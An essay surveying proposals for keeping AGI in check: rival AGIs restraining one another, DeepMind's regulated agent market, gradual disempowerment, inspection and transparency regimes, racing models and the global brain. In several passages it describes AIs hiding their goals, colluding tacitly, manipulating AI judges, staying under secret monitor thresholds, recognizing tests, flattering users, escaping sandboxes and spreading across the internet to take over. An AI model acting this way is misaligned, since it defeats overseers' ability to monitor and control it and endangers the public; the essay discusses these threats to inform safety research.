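Having many AGIs is a weak defense against one that grows fast. Going from 100 AGIs to a million only triples the time before the fast one is as strong as all the others combined. The defenders may also have less time than the table suggests. If the other 99 recognize the danger only when the fast one is ten times as strong as each of them, half the time has already passed. If only nine of the 99 are willing to act, the first row of the table applies.

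Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a rogue AGI would have trouble seizing the others' resources, which would give the community time to respond like an immune system. They accepted that this depended on how fast the takeoff was. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that a takeoff could be soft for ten years, making everyone complacent, and then turn hard after a hardware breakthrough.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, doubted that a lone AGI could pull ahead quickly, arguing that open-ended improvement comes from a scientific community because individuals get stuck in their own assumptions. A runaway would therefore need many AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would be slower than people feared. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* similarly argues that if progress is the combined effort of 30,000 people, one human-level AI would add almost nothing to it, and would do better to work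 as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware.

Both arguments depend on an AI being one worker, but software can copy itself. Anyone with enough computers could run 30,000 copies of an AI, and those copies might be the only community it needed. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well.

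Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hall thought a community of AGIs trading with one another could improve rapidly together and leave humans behind. This is also a problem for the mutual check, because no AGI would outgrow the rest, so none would look like a rogue.

### Peace among the AGIs, at human expense

AGIs that can restrain one another can also combine against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGIs with similar designs might coordinate better than humans do, and that this could be enough to give them the advantage even if none of them was superintelligent. Omohundro wanted the contract to include human rights, but also formal procedures for changing it. Humans might have little say in those changes if they could no longer help enforce the contract.

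Simple programs already do something like this. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price by watching the market, without communicating. In some of these experiments, an algorithm that cut its price set off a temporary price war and learned to stop doing so. Peers punished defectors, as in Omohundro's mechanism, but here the punishment hurt customers by keeping prices high.

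An AGI could also gain more by pretending to cooperate than by really cooperating. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that AGIs could hide their goals far better than people can, and an AGI that did so would get all the benefits of cooperation and keep the option of betrayal.

They also noted that a soft takeoff might favor the AGIs with the fewest scruples. If respecting human values slows an AGI's growth or raises its expenses, an AGI that doesn't respect them can grow a little faster or charge a little less. A slow takeoff gives the community time to catch a rogue, but over that time competition can also change what the community considers normal.

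The builders' side can reply that laws change incentives. Dumping poison in a river saves a company money unless the fine is large enough. Laws could restrain AGIs in the same way if someone could detect their offenses and impose severe enough penalties. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the enforcers would themselves have to be AGIs with good values. Every structural proposal faces this difficulty in some form.

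### A market with rules for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have drawn up the most detailed recent plan for such enforcement. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI". To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might have a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze the trends, and then write the summary itself. Together the agents can do work that none of them could do alone, so tests of individual agents could miss an AGI that arrives this way.

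Their plan has four layers: the design of the market where agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would be a sandbox with controlled connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Many of its rules resemble what Omohundro asked for in 2009.

| What Omohundro wanted | What Tomašev and colleagues propose | Difficulty |
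|---|---|---|
| Members monitor one another | Tamper-resistant records of decisions, and AI judges that check finished work | Agents may manipulate the judges |
| Groups punish offenders | An agent deposits money before risky tasks and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence | Assigning blame is hard when many agents contributed |
| Nobody becomes too powerful | Taxes on excessive computing power, and limits that tighten when capabilities jump | Agents may stay just below any limit they know about |
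| No harmful collusion | Software that searches trading records for circular deals and price-fixing | Agents can collude without communicating |
| Somebody watches the watchers | Several independent human bodies with authority to intervene | People or AIs may capture the central machinery |

The plan includes "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, which would slow or stop trading after a sudden surge in activity. The overseers would keep some of the thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just under them. The plan would also charge a high fee to an agent that tried to fill a shared database with material that was 95% redundant, and a low fee to one that added something new.

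Unlike in 2009, the members no longer enforce the contract by themselves. The market needs a central registry, overseers and somebody able to halt everything. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that whoever captured these controls could disable them or use them as a weapon. They also acknowledge that the agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so is a possible way out of the sandbox. Human approval of important actions would help, but a capable system could overwhelm the reviewers with requests.

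Safety checks put careful agents at a disadvantage, so Tomašev and colleagues propose issuing safety certificates, in the hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents. They admit that an agent's risks are often hard to estimate in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for economies of AI agents, lists the disadvantage to careful agents among the problems its framework does not yet model, along with the gap between showing that each agent is safe and showing that the whole network is.

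Tomašev and colleagues propose all of this but ran no experiment, and they describe many of the measures as undeveloped. They expect the layers to protect one another only if the layers fail for mostly unrelated reasons, which is doubtful if similar models act as traders, judges and overseers. They also require every agent to be individually aligned, so the market is not a substitute for good values. Their best argument for many agents over one is that outsiders can observe and regulate transactions between agents more easily than thoughts inside a single mind.

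### Losing control without a rogue

AGIs that check one another are looking for one that misbehaves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even if none of them does. Every AI might do what its owner asked, and people could still end up with no influence over their own societies.

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labor has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, most of that income stops going to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and with automated police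 and soldiers it has less to fear from them. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge out of principle would fall behind those that did not.

Kulveit and colleagues considered the mutual-check argument as applied to institutions, in which the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. They answered that institutions' influence on one another does not inherently favor human welfare. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Solving a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their incomes but come to rely on the state, which no longer depends on them.

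Hanson described this same future as a comfortable retirement. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for some time while their share of economic power shrank toward nothing, but they think even necessities could become unaffordable if AIs outbid people for land and energy. The two sides disagree about whether property rights would last once owners could no longer defend them. Hanson thinks they would, because the AIs would need law themselves, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentives to work against those rights.

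Neither side has tested its view, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to adapt, but it would only postpone the problem if progress later resumed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates to represent individual people. Ordinary citizens, as well as companies and states, would then have AGIs on their side, which would revive the mutual check in another form. But the delegates would face the same competition, which would also push companies and countries to evade any limits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

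## Making AGI projects visible to everyone

Governments, rivals and other AGIs can restrain a dangerous AGI project only if they know about it. Several writers therefore wanted outsiders to be able to observe AGI projects, whether or not the projects published their code. They disagreed about who those outsiders should be.

### Who watches whom

In surveillance, an authority watches everyone else. The engineer Steve Mann coined the word "sousveillance", from the French *sous* ("under"), for the reverse, such as when someone films a police officer with a phone. In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, Mann (2016) argues that surveillance alone often captures only part of the truth.

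David Brin, a science fiction writer, wanted everybody to be able to watch everybody. His book *The Transparent Society* (1998) opens with two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through the cameras, including those inside police headquarters. Brin (2016) retold the story and argued that it is shortsighted to think anyone can stop the powerful from watching people, so people need to watch them in return.

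Under surveillance, an authority might detect a reckless AGI project by noticing that a company was buying huge numbers of computers or hiring every specialist in a field. Sousveillance depends on people closer to the work, such as an engineer who records a failed safety test that managers want to hide. With mutual visibility, rival laboratories and foreign governments could also check on the project. Unlike the other two arrangements, surveillance is unlikely to expose an AGI project run by the authority itself.

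Goertzel discussed sousveillance with Brin in an *H+ Magazine* interview, which Futurismic excerpted in *David Brin talks sousveillance* (23 May 2011). Brin expected people to look closely at anyone who might be cheating or scheming and to leave everyone else alone, partly because others would catch them prying. He called this "reciprocal accountability" and thought it was the basis of markets, democracy and science. Goertzel thought this was possible, but that spying might instead become so normal that nobody had any privacy, or that companies might make their employees watch one another. An AGI laboratory that did the latter could be transparent to its own staff but closed to outsiders. Goertzel was less worried later that year, when he cited Brin to defend the AI Nanny's cameras.

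A reader of the Futurismic post asked who would enforce reciprocal accountability. If everyone shares the job, either each person has a reason to let somebody else take the risk of going first, or a mob forms. The reader added that ordinary neighbors had made most of the accusations in the witch hunts, and that professional watchers at least have no personal grudge and can be replaced. This is a serious problem for AGI because most of the public couldn't tell a dangerous experiment from a routine one. Brin has remained optimistic, writing that people could apply the accountability methods of the past two centuries to AI "with almost trivial ease". But those methods were developed to watch people, and a camera in a laboratory does not show what a machine has learned.

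### Detectors and machine inspectors

In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit on 8 September 2007, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) called on governments and security firms to extend the networks that track computer viruses. The new detectors would look for "self-willed" machine intelligence that had evolved by itself or that someone had released, by accident or on purpose.

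Hughes's example was that week's news about the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had taken over as many as two million computers. When a researcher repeatedly tried to download the program for study, the infected machines attacked the researcher's connection. A security director at IBM said he had never seen an automated response like it. Hughes didn't think such programs had to be intelligent to be a problem, since cockroaches and rats aren't very intelligent either. As an existing model for international control, he pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which 40 countries restricted trade in supercomputers and cryptographic software.

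This kind of detector finds an AI only after it is running, which might be too late in a hard takeoff. Hughes also worried that the police would probably need AI themselves and might not be able to control it. He compared them to a soldier who takes an elephant into battle.

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wanted to catch dangerous projects earlier. His *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison. In nuclear inspection, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes it, states first declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors then take measurements, check the layout of buildings and keep facilities under observation. To find secret facilities, inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

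Shulman and Armstrong thought AI would be much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because it requires no rare radioactive material, only skilled researchers and computers. Inspectors would need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both. They would also have less time, because a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be too strong for other countries to punish, as they can a state that secretly builds a bomb. But states have more reason to agree on AI, because an accident in one country could kill everyone in the world.

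Shulman's solution was to use machines as inspectors. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a machine inspector could have unlimited access to a country's secrets because it would be able to report only treaty violations. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel likewise explored how surveillance could protect people while preserving their privacy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that closely cooperating groups of copied software minds could help solve global coordination problems but might also override human values.

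An inspector that can send only one word, "violation" or "compliance", protects secrets very well. But the accused government will deny the charge, and other governments will want evidence before they act. That evidence may be exactly what the inspector is supposed to keep secret. Both sides also have to trust the inspector's programming, so they need an AI that reliably does what they intend. Building such an inspector is a much smaller task than building a Nanny, since it needs no robots and no theory of human welfare.

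### Hibbard's campaign against secret projects

Hibbard wanted to change public opinion first. He argued in his 2008 paper that AI designers owe everyone transparency, and he spent much of the next two decades trying to persuade people of it. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page of his writings, lists an October 2015 article calling for more transparent AI development, then an article and petition called "Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" on 11 March 2016. Goertzel, one of his co-authors, also wrote a reply to the responses. In October 2016 Hibbard made the same case to the White House, and in February 2017 he complained that the Asilomar AI Principles, a widely publicized set of guidelines, should have included transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected an article he wrote on the subject in 2023.

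Five days after the petition was published, Hibbard defended it in a reply to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander worried that open-source AI would help a malicious "Dr. Evil" or a careless "Dr. Amoral" build something dangerous. Hibbard answered that the first human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions had. It would also have to learn from the world, and both its computers and this contact would make it hard to hide. If the public insisted, governments could find secret projects, with AI helping in the search, and stop them.

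He disagreed with the builders who hoped that many AGIs would check one another. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world, because the first systems would earn money to buy more intelligence and latecomers would never catch up. He most feared that the owners of these AIs would use them to manipulate people. An AI could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation or create subtle peer pressure, and he thought people could resist this only if they knew what the AI was for. He didn't trust regulation alone, because AI is so complicated that the companies might end up controlling their regulators. He also asked how anyone could know that "Dr. Good" really is good if Dr. Good works in secret.

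Hibbard's model was the Volkswagen scandal. Trade secrecy had allowed the company to misrepresent what its emissions software did, and he wanted the public to be as angry about secret AI projects as Volkswagen's customers were about their cars. He didn't mention that researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the cheating without reading any code, by measuring exhaust while the cars were on the road. Regulators had missed it because the software recognized the official laboratory test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during that test.

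### Hidden projects and unwelcome watchers

Hibbard's confidence that AI would be hard to hide was unusual in this debate. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several writers who thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, but reply that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even modest surveillance might detect. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that private developers are less likely to stay hidden as government surveillance improves.

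The growth of data centers has strengthened this reply only for training, since a small group can still run a stolen or downloaded model unnoticed. A large company has less need to hide, because it already has data centers for its ordinary business. A satellite can find a data center, but it can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new system.

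Even inspectors on site would need a way to recognize an AGI project, and Goertzel and Pitt had argued that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI. Modern regulators partly avoid this problem by counting the computing operations used to train a model, which an inspector can measure. But the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more ability from the same computation.

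According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Mark Walker argued that mass surveillance would face widespread sabotage unless it respected privacy. He suggested that cameras could automatically remove private details, such as pictures of people, and still transmit pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this was probably impossible, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. An AGI project that everyone can see is also easier to rob or attack. The economist James Miller suggested that a country losing the race to AGI might start a nuclear war to stop the leader, though it would have to know it was losing.

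### When knowing more makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine how such knowledge affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

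A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". When *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's.

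Take two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

- **Nobody's capability is known.** Each team has half a chance of winning. If it reduces a complete set of precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/2, but so does its chance of causing a disaster. It gains nothing, so both teams stay completely safe.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team's best safety level is *c*/2. Weak teams cut more corners because they need to.
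- **Both capabilities are public.** The stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Its rival then can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two possible pairs of teams and the average over all pairs.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.6 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.6 and 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
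| Their own | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 60% | 0% | 42% |

Public information triples the risk when the race is close, because the leader can see the rival right behind it, but removes the risk when the lead is large, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. In this example the close races affect the average more, so the average risk goes up.

This isn't true for every set of numbers. If *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, the average risk is 50% when nobody knows anything, 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when everything is public. Ignorance is still safest, but full visibility is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, and more secrecy in the opposite case. They added that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need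 for an agreement.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described real developers as close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that compare their models on public benchmarks every month can no longer be that ignorant. The choice now is mostly between private and public knowledge, and the paper's model doesn't establish which is better in general.

The model also lets teams learn only about one another's capability. They can't observe one another's precautions or make a deal about them. Hibbard wanted to know what an AI was for and how it worked. If rivals could see that everyone was taking precautions, each would have less reason to fear losing the race by being careful, and they could agree to be careful and check that the others kept the agreement. The safest policy may therefore be to publish precautions widely and keep progress fairly private.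 Companies have a commercial reason to do nearly the opposite, because they attract customers by publishing high scores rather than descriptions of safety failures.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Some governments now require AI companies to publish part of what Hibbard wanted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The public can't get these reports through a records request. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. Both laws depend on developers to count their own operations, much as nuclear inspection starts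 from what countries declare, but neither law has inspectors who routinely check those counts with their own measurements.

Companies can also publish incidents voluntarily. But they choose what to include and when, and they can disclose only what they have noticed.

Outside assessors can check a company's account against material the public never sees. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places, and discussed what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. METR promised another review if the published text contained changes that materially affected its opinion. It made the same promise in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment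 of the risks from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). These promises are a useful check on redaction, because a company that removed something important would risk a public correction.

These arrangements give outsiders different views of a project.

| Arrangement | Who can see what | Who can hold information back |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | The public sees safety policies; the state also sees incident reports | The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can |
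| Incidents a company publishes itself | Anyone can read the company's account | The company decides what to include |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | METR saw the unredacted report and other materials; the public sees Anthropic's redacted version and METR's review | Anthropic redacts its own report; METR can publish a further review if the changes affect its opinion |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison overstates METR's position, because bank examiners have legal authority to be there, whereas METR has access because Anthropic offered it. Still, employee-like access lets METR see much more than a report prepared by the company, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a problem by leaving it out of the report.

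The power to redact is easy to abuse, but the race model suggests a good use for it. An assessor can examine a company's progress and precautions together, then publish its findings about the precautions without telling rivals how close they are to each other. Human assessors would then be doing roughly the job Shulman had in mind for machine inspectors. An assessor with enough access to two rival companies could in principle help each confirm that the other was keeping a safety agreement, but it couldn't check a laboratory that gave it no access.

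Even with access to a model, assessors can't easily tell whether its good behavior in a test would continue elsewhere, because models can sometimes recognize tests. Regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests, and the solution was to measure emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to study models during ordinary use, but developers hold most records of that use, and those records are full of their customers' private conversations.

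## Growing AGI inside the global brain

Outsiders can inspect an AGI project only if there is a distinct machine to inspect. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from the global brain, the network of people and their computers, and doubted that it would ever be a distinct machine.

The idea of a global brain goes back to the nineteenth century, when Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism. H. G. Wells later proposed a "world brain" of knowledge open to everyone, and Peter Russell popularized the name "global brain" in the 1980s. Heylighen and Goertzel founded a research group on the subject in 1996, according to Heylighen's *The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web.

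Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen also tried to make the web learn as a brain does. In a brain, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one fires soon after the other. Their software strengthened or created a link between two web pages when a reader visited both within a short time. Suggested links that few readers used faded away. Each reader therefore benefited from what earlier readers had found, without an editor deciding which pages belonged together.

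### The brain in a vat

Heylighen argued against a stand-alone superintelligence in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a critique of Chalmers's article on the singularity. He objected that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange of perception and action with the outside world, so a closed system can't reach superhuman ability just by thinking. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also argued that a society of many minds always outmatches an individual mind. If both points are right, superintelligence has to come from improving the whole network.

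Goertzel questioned Heylighen about this in a 2011 interview on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Heylighen said that the only practical way to get enough contact with the world was to use every available sensor, including billions of people with smartphones. He thought the knowledge people had put online mattered more than any local AGI, and suspected that even Watson, IBM's question-answering system, would be of little use without that knowledge. Goertzel replied that Watson merely looked up existing answers, whereas a real AGI would use what it read in its own thinking and question all of it.

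Heylighen's argument works well against a sealed computer, but few AGI builders planned to seal theirs. An AGI with an internet connection may need the world's data without needing the people who supply that data to approve of what it does.

### Why a network seemed safer

The FAQ calls the fear that AI will replace humanity "groundless" from the global brain perspective, because the network's participants control it together and its goals are theirs. If people stopped using it, it would cease to exist. Heylighen compared it to a market, which generally supplies what consumers want even though nobody runs it.

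He accepted that markets also produce crashes, inequality and pollution, and thought an international body might have to change the network's rules now and then. He also granted that people could use the network to build bombs as well as to cure cancer. The FAQ also argues that groups in the network gain such an advantage that everyone else has to join. This weakens the option of quitting, because a country that left in protest would fall behind those that stayed.

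Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, listed four main dangers:

- failures that cascade through a tightly connected world;
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality;
- a passive way of life that erodes human abilities;
- a conservative backlash against rapid change.

He suggested precautions, including a "global immune system", and still expected something close to a return to Eden within a few decades.

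Goertzel was more worried about freedom. In the interview, Heylighen said that people would have as much of it as they wanted, because the global brain would rank options like a search engine and anyone could scroll past the top suggestion. Goertzel answered that a well-organized system that influences people unconsciously leaves them less free than a chaotic environment does, even if they feel just as free. Such a system might also produce people who don't want to scroll past the top suggestion. Both men saw commercial secrecy as a problem, because users could not tell whether Google or Amazon ranked things to serve itself. This is a serious exception to the claim that everyone controls the network together, since the owner of the ranking algorithm controls much more of it than the people who click.

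### Goertzel's incubator

Goertzel and Pitt respected the global brain but expected self-improving AGI to overtake it unless somebody restricted AGI development. They still wanted to link AGI to the network, because AGI's early development might go differently if it learned from a wide range of people.

In the interview, Goertzel predicted that AGIs would come to dominate the global brain and then outgrow its human portion, having used it as an "incubator". Some would stay linked with people and advance at a modest pace, while others would leave and develop in ways humans could not follow. He saw no clear reason why this would destroy humanity.

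Heylighen's network was supposed to keep people in control permanently. Goertzel's network gives them influence over an AGI's early development, which is much less useful if the AGI drops its early values after leaving the network. Goertzel and Pitt proposed two ways to use that influence while it lasted.

### Feedback from many people at once

One proposal was to move the game-world lessons into popular online worlds, where many players could react to the AGI's behavior at once. Researchers had already recorded people playing in a virtual restaurant to capture social behavior and language. Goertzel and Pitt suggested giving more weight to players whom others accepted socially, which the software might estimate from how often other players came back to talk to them.

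A large group of teachers makes an AGI less dependent on one teacher's prejudices. But popularity is a poor measure of ethics, and the people who volunteer to teach may not be typical. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay was a crude test of learning, because some of the messages only repeated what users had told it to say, but it was good evidence of the kind of people who may volunteer to teach an AGI.

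In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, a failure that involved no sabotage. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because most people like to hear that they are right, collecting ratings from more of them does not cancel out this bias.

### Blending values instead of averaging them

The other method was to gather human values online and use them to set an AGI's top goals. Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, had separated the content of an AGI's goals from the machinery that pursues and preserves them, so the public could supply the content while engineers built the machinery. Goertzel and Pitt proposed asking people directly, recording their reactions to hypothetical cases, and drawing on social media and Wikipedia. They cited a precedent from 2007, when the New Zealand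 Police invited the public to help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

Goertzel's "coherent aggregated volition" would combine people's conflicting raw opinions into a compact, consistent set of values close to those humanity holds collectively. Goertzel and Pitt give the example of Bob Jones, who badly wants to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would discard the murderous wish because it conflicts with Bob's own aspiration, while Goertzel's version would discard it because it is rare and fits poorly with humanity's other values. Yudkowsky's version is safer for the Martians in this respect, because a common prejudice could pass Goertzel's test.

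Some readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", as LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains, so Goertzel changed the name. A blend keeps the essential parts of several views and combines them into something new. The method for producing one came from a book by Adam Kahane, who had used it with political opponents in South Africa as apartheid ended. It would work roughly like this:

1. Organizers bring together people who disagree deeply and would not normally meet.
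2. The participants explore possible futures together in great detail, and talk about how they feel.
3. Concrete cases loosen their abstract positions, and options appear that neither side had considered.
4. They draft a blend that keeps what matters most to each side.
5. Each side decides whether the draft contains enough of its own view. If it doesn't, they go on talking.
6. Developers use the result to help set the AGI's top goals.

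Suppose two groups disagree about when an AGI may interfere with risks that people take with their own lives. A "liberty" group, 80% of the population, says never, while a "protection" group, the other 20%, says whenever serious harm is likely. A halfway compromise might be to interfere whenever the risk of death exceeds 50%, which neither group likes.

So they discuss cases. An experienced mountaineer sets out on a dangerous route, and the protection group realizes it doesn't want the AGI to stop her. A man throws away his insulin because of a false story he read an hour ago, and the liberty group realizes it doesn't consider this a free choice. They draft a rule under which the AGI explains the risks, may delay a decision by one day if it is based on false information, and then respects the person's decision. Each group scores every rule from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 means the rule preserves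 enough of its view.

| Rule | Liberty group (80%) | Protection group (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never interfere | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Always prevent serious harm | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Interfere above a 50% risk of death | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Explain, delay for a day, then respect the choice | 8 | 7 | 7.8 |

The weighted average favors "never interfere", which the smaller group rejects. Only the blend is acceptable to both.

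Goertzel and Pitt preferred this process to Yudkowsky's because people would do the extrapolating themselves instead of leaving it to a program. They also saw no strong reason to believe that humanity's wishes would converge on their own.

### Vetoes, sorting and haste

Requiring everyone's agreement protects minorities, but it also lets anyone who would lose from a blend block it. In the example, suppose the AGI will never interfere if the talks fail. The liberty group scores that outcome 10 and the blend 8, so it gains by claiming that the draft misses the essence of its view. Nobody can disprove this, because only the group can say what that essence is.

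Agreement gets harder as the number of groups grows, even if they are all sincere. If each of 100 groups has a 99% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, the chance that all accept it is about 37%. Requiring only 80% approval would end most deadlocks, but it would also let the liberty group decide alone.

South Africans had a strong reason to reach a settlement, since many of them feared a civil war. An AGI's developers may be quite happy with the outcome if the public can't agree, because the developers would then choose its goals themselves.

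Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that online discussion can make blending difficult. Blending requires long, courteous exchanges between people who would not choose each other's company. The internet helps people with rare interests find one another, but it also lets them avoid everyone else, and personalized search results reinforce what they already believe. Short posts encourage skimming and quick retorts. Goertzel and Pitt hoped for better tools and good moderators, and suggested that an AGI might moderate. That would make it easier to moderate discussion on a large scale, but the AGI would then be influencing the discussion that sets its own goals.

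Kahane's best-known South African exercise, at Mont Fleur in 1991 and 1992, had 22 participants. Nobody has shown how to run such an exercise with billions of people, and Goertzel and Pitt's proposal depends on doing so before the first very powerful AGI exists.

### Asking the public

Developers have tried simpler kinds of consultation. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The software, Polis, sorted voters into groups with similar opinions and looked for statements that every group supported. A statement's score is roughly the product of the groups' approval rates. If the groups again make up 80% and 20% of voters, a statement approved by 80% of each group scores 0.64, while one approved by 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller scores only 0.19,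 even though both have 80% support overall.

Anthropic trained a small model on the public's principles. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes, so public input can shape a working model. But Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to create agreement by talking, and Polis finds agreement that already exists. Statements that split the groups scored badly and dropped out, which left the hardest disagreements unresolved.

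A Google DeepMind experiment published in 2024 came closer to blending. People in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted a statement for each small group, then revised it after the members criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. This supports the idea of an AI moderator, but the participants were not setting an AI's goals, and nobody lost anything by agreeing.

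In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people from various countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others. Consulting people this way avoids deadlock because the company has the final say and can overrule objectors, but it doesn't produce a consensus.

Any online consultation also has to establish who is human. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Within days, journalists went from hailing it as the arrival of AGI to reporting that people could pose as agents there. One researcher tried to tell people from agents by the timing of their posts, on the theory that bots post at more regular intervals. AGIs posing as people would be a worse problem for Goertzel and Pitt's plan, because they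 could help choose their own goals.

### When AGIs make up most of the network

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that even if intelligence needs a society, AGIs could form one. An AGI could spread across the internet and seize control of much of it. Copies of one AGI that communicate perfectly might be better understood as parts of a single mind than as separate individuals. Without careful control, these copies could come to make up most of the global brain and act against the wishes of the rest.

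Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a precedent for rapid spread across the internet, the Slammer worm, which infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. An AGI would need far more computing power than a worm, so it could not use most of those machines. However, it could also spread openly, as a product that people want.

The balance could change quickly. If, to use made-up numbers, eight billion people share the network with one billion AGIs, and each AGI does ten times as much thinking as a person, the AGIs do about 56% of the thinking. Heylighen's assurance that the network's goals will be humanity's goals depends on humans making up most of it. People could still lose control of superintelligence even if he is entirely right about where it will arise.

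### What today's models learned from people

Heylighen was right about the importance of what people put online, since today's models learned from it and many search the web as they work. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) updates his social view by describing a "society of thought" that debates inside every reasoning model. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further. In a talk covered in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

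But a society of thought inside a model has no human members and runs on one company's computers. That fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's reply better than Heylighen's hopes. In 2026, models and teams of agents also solved famous open problems in mathematics, some of them with very little human help. They relied on centuries of human mathematics, so they were hardly brains in vats, but they did not need people to take part while they worked.

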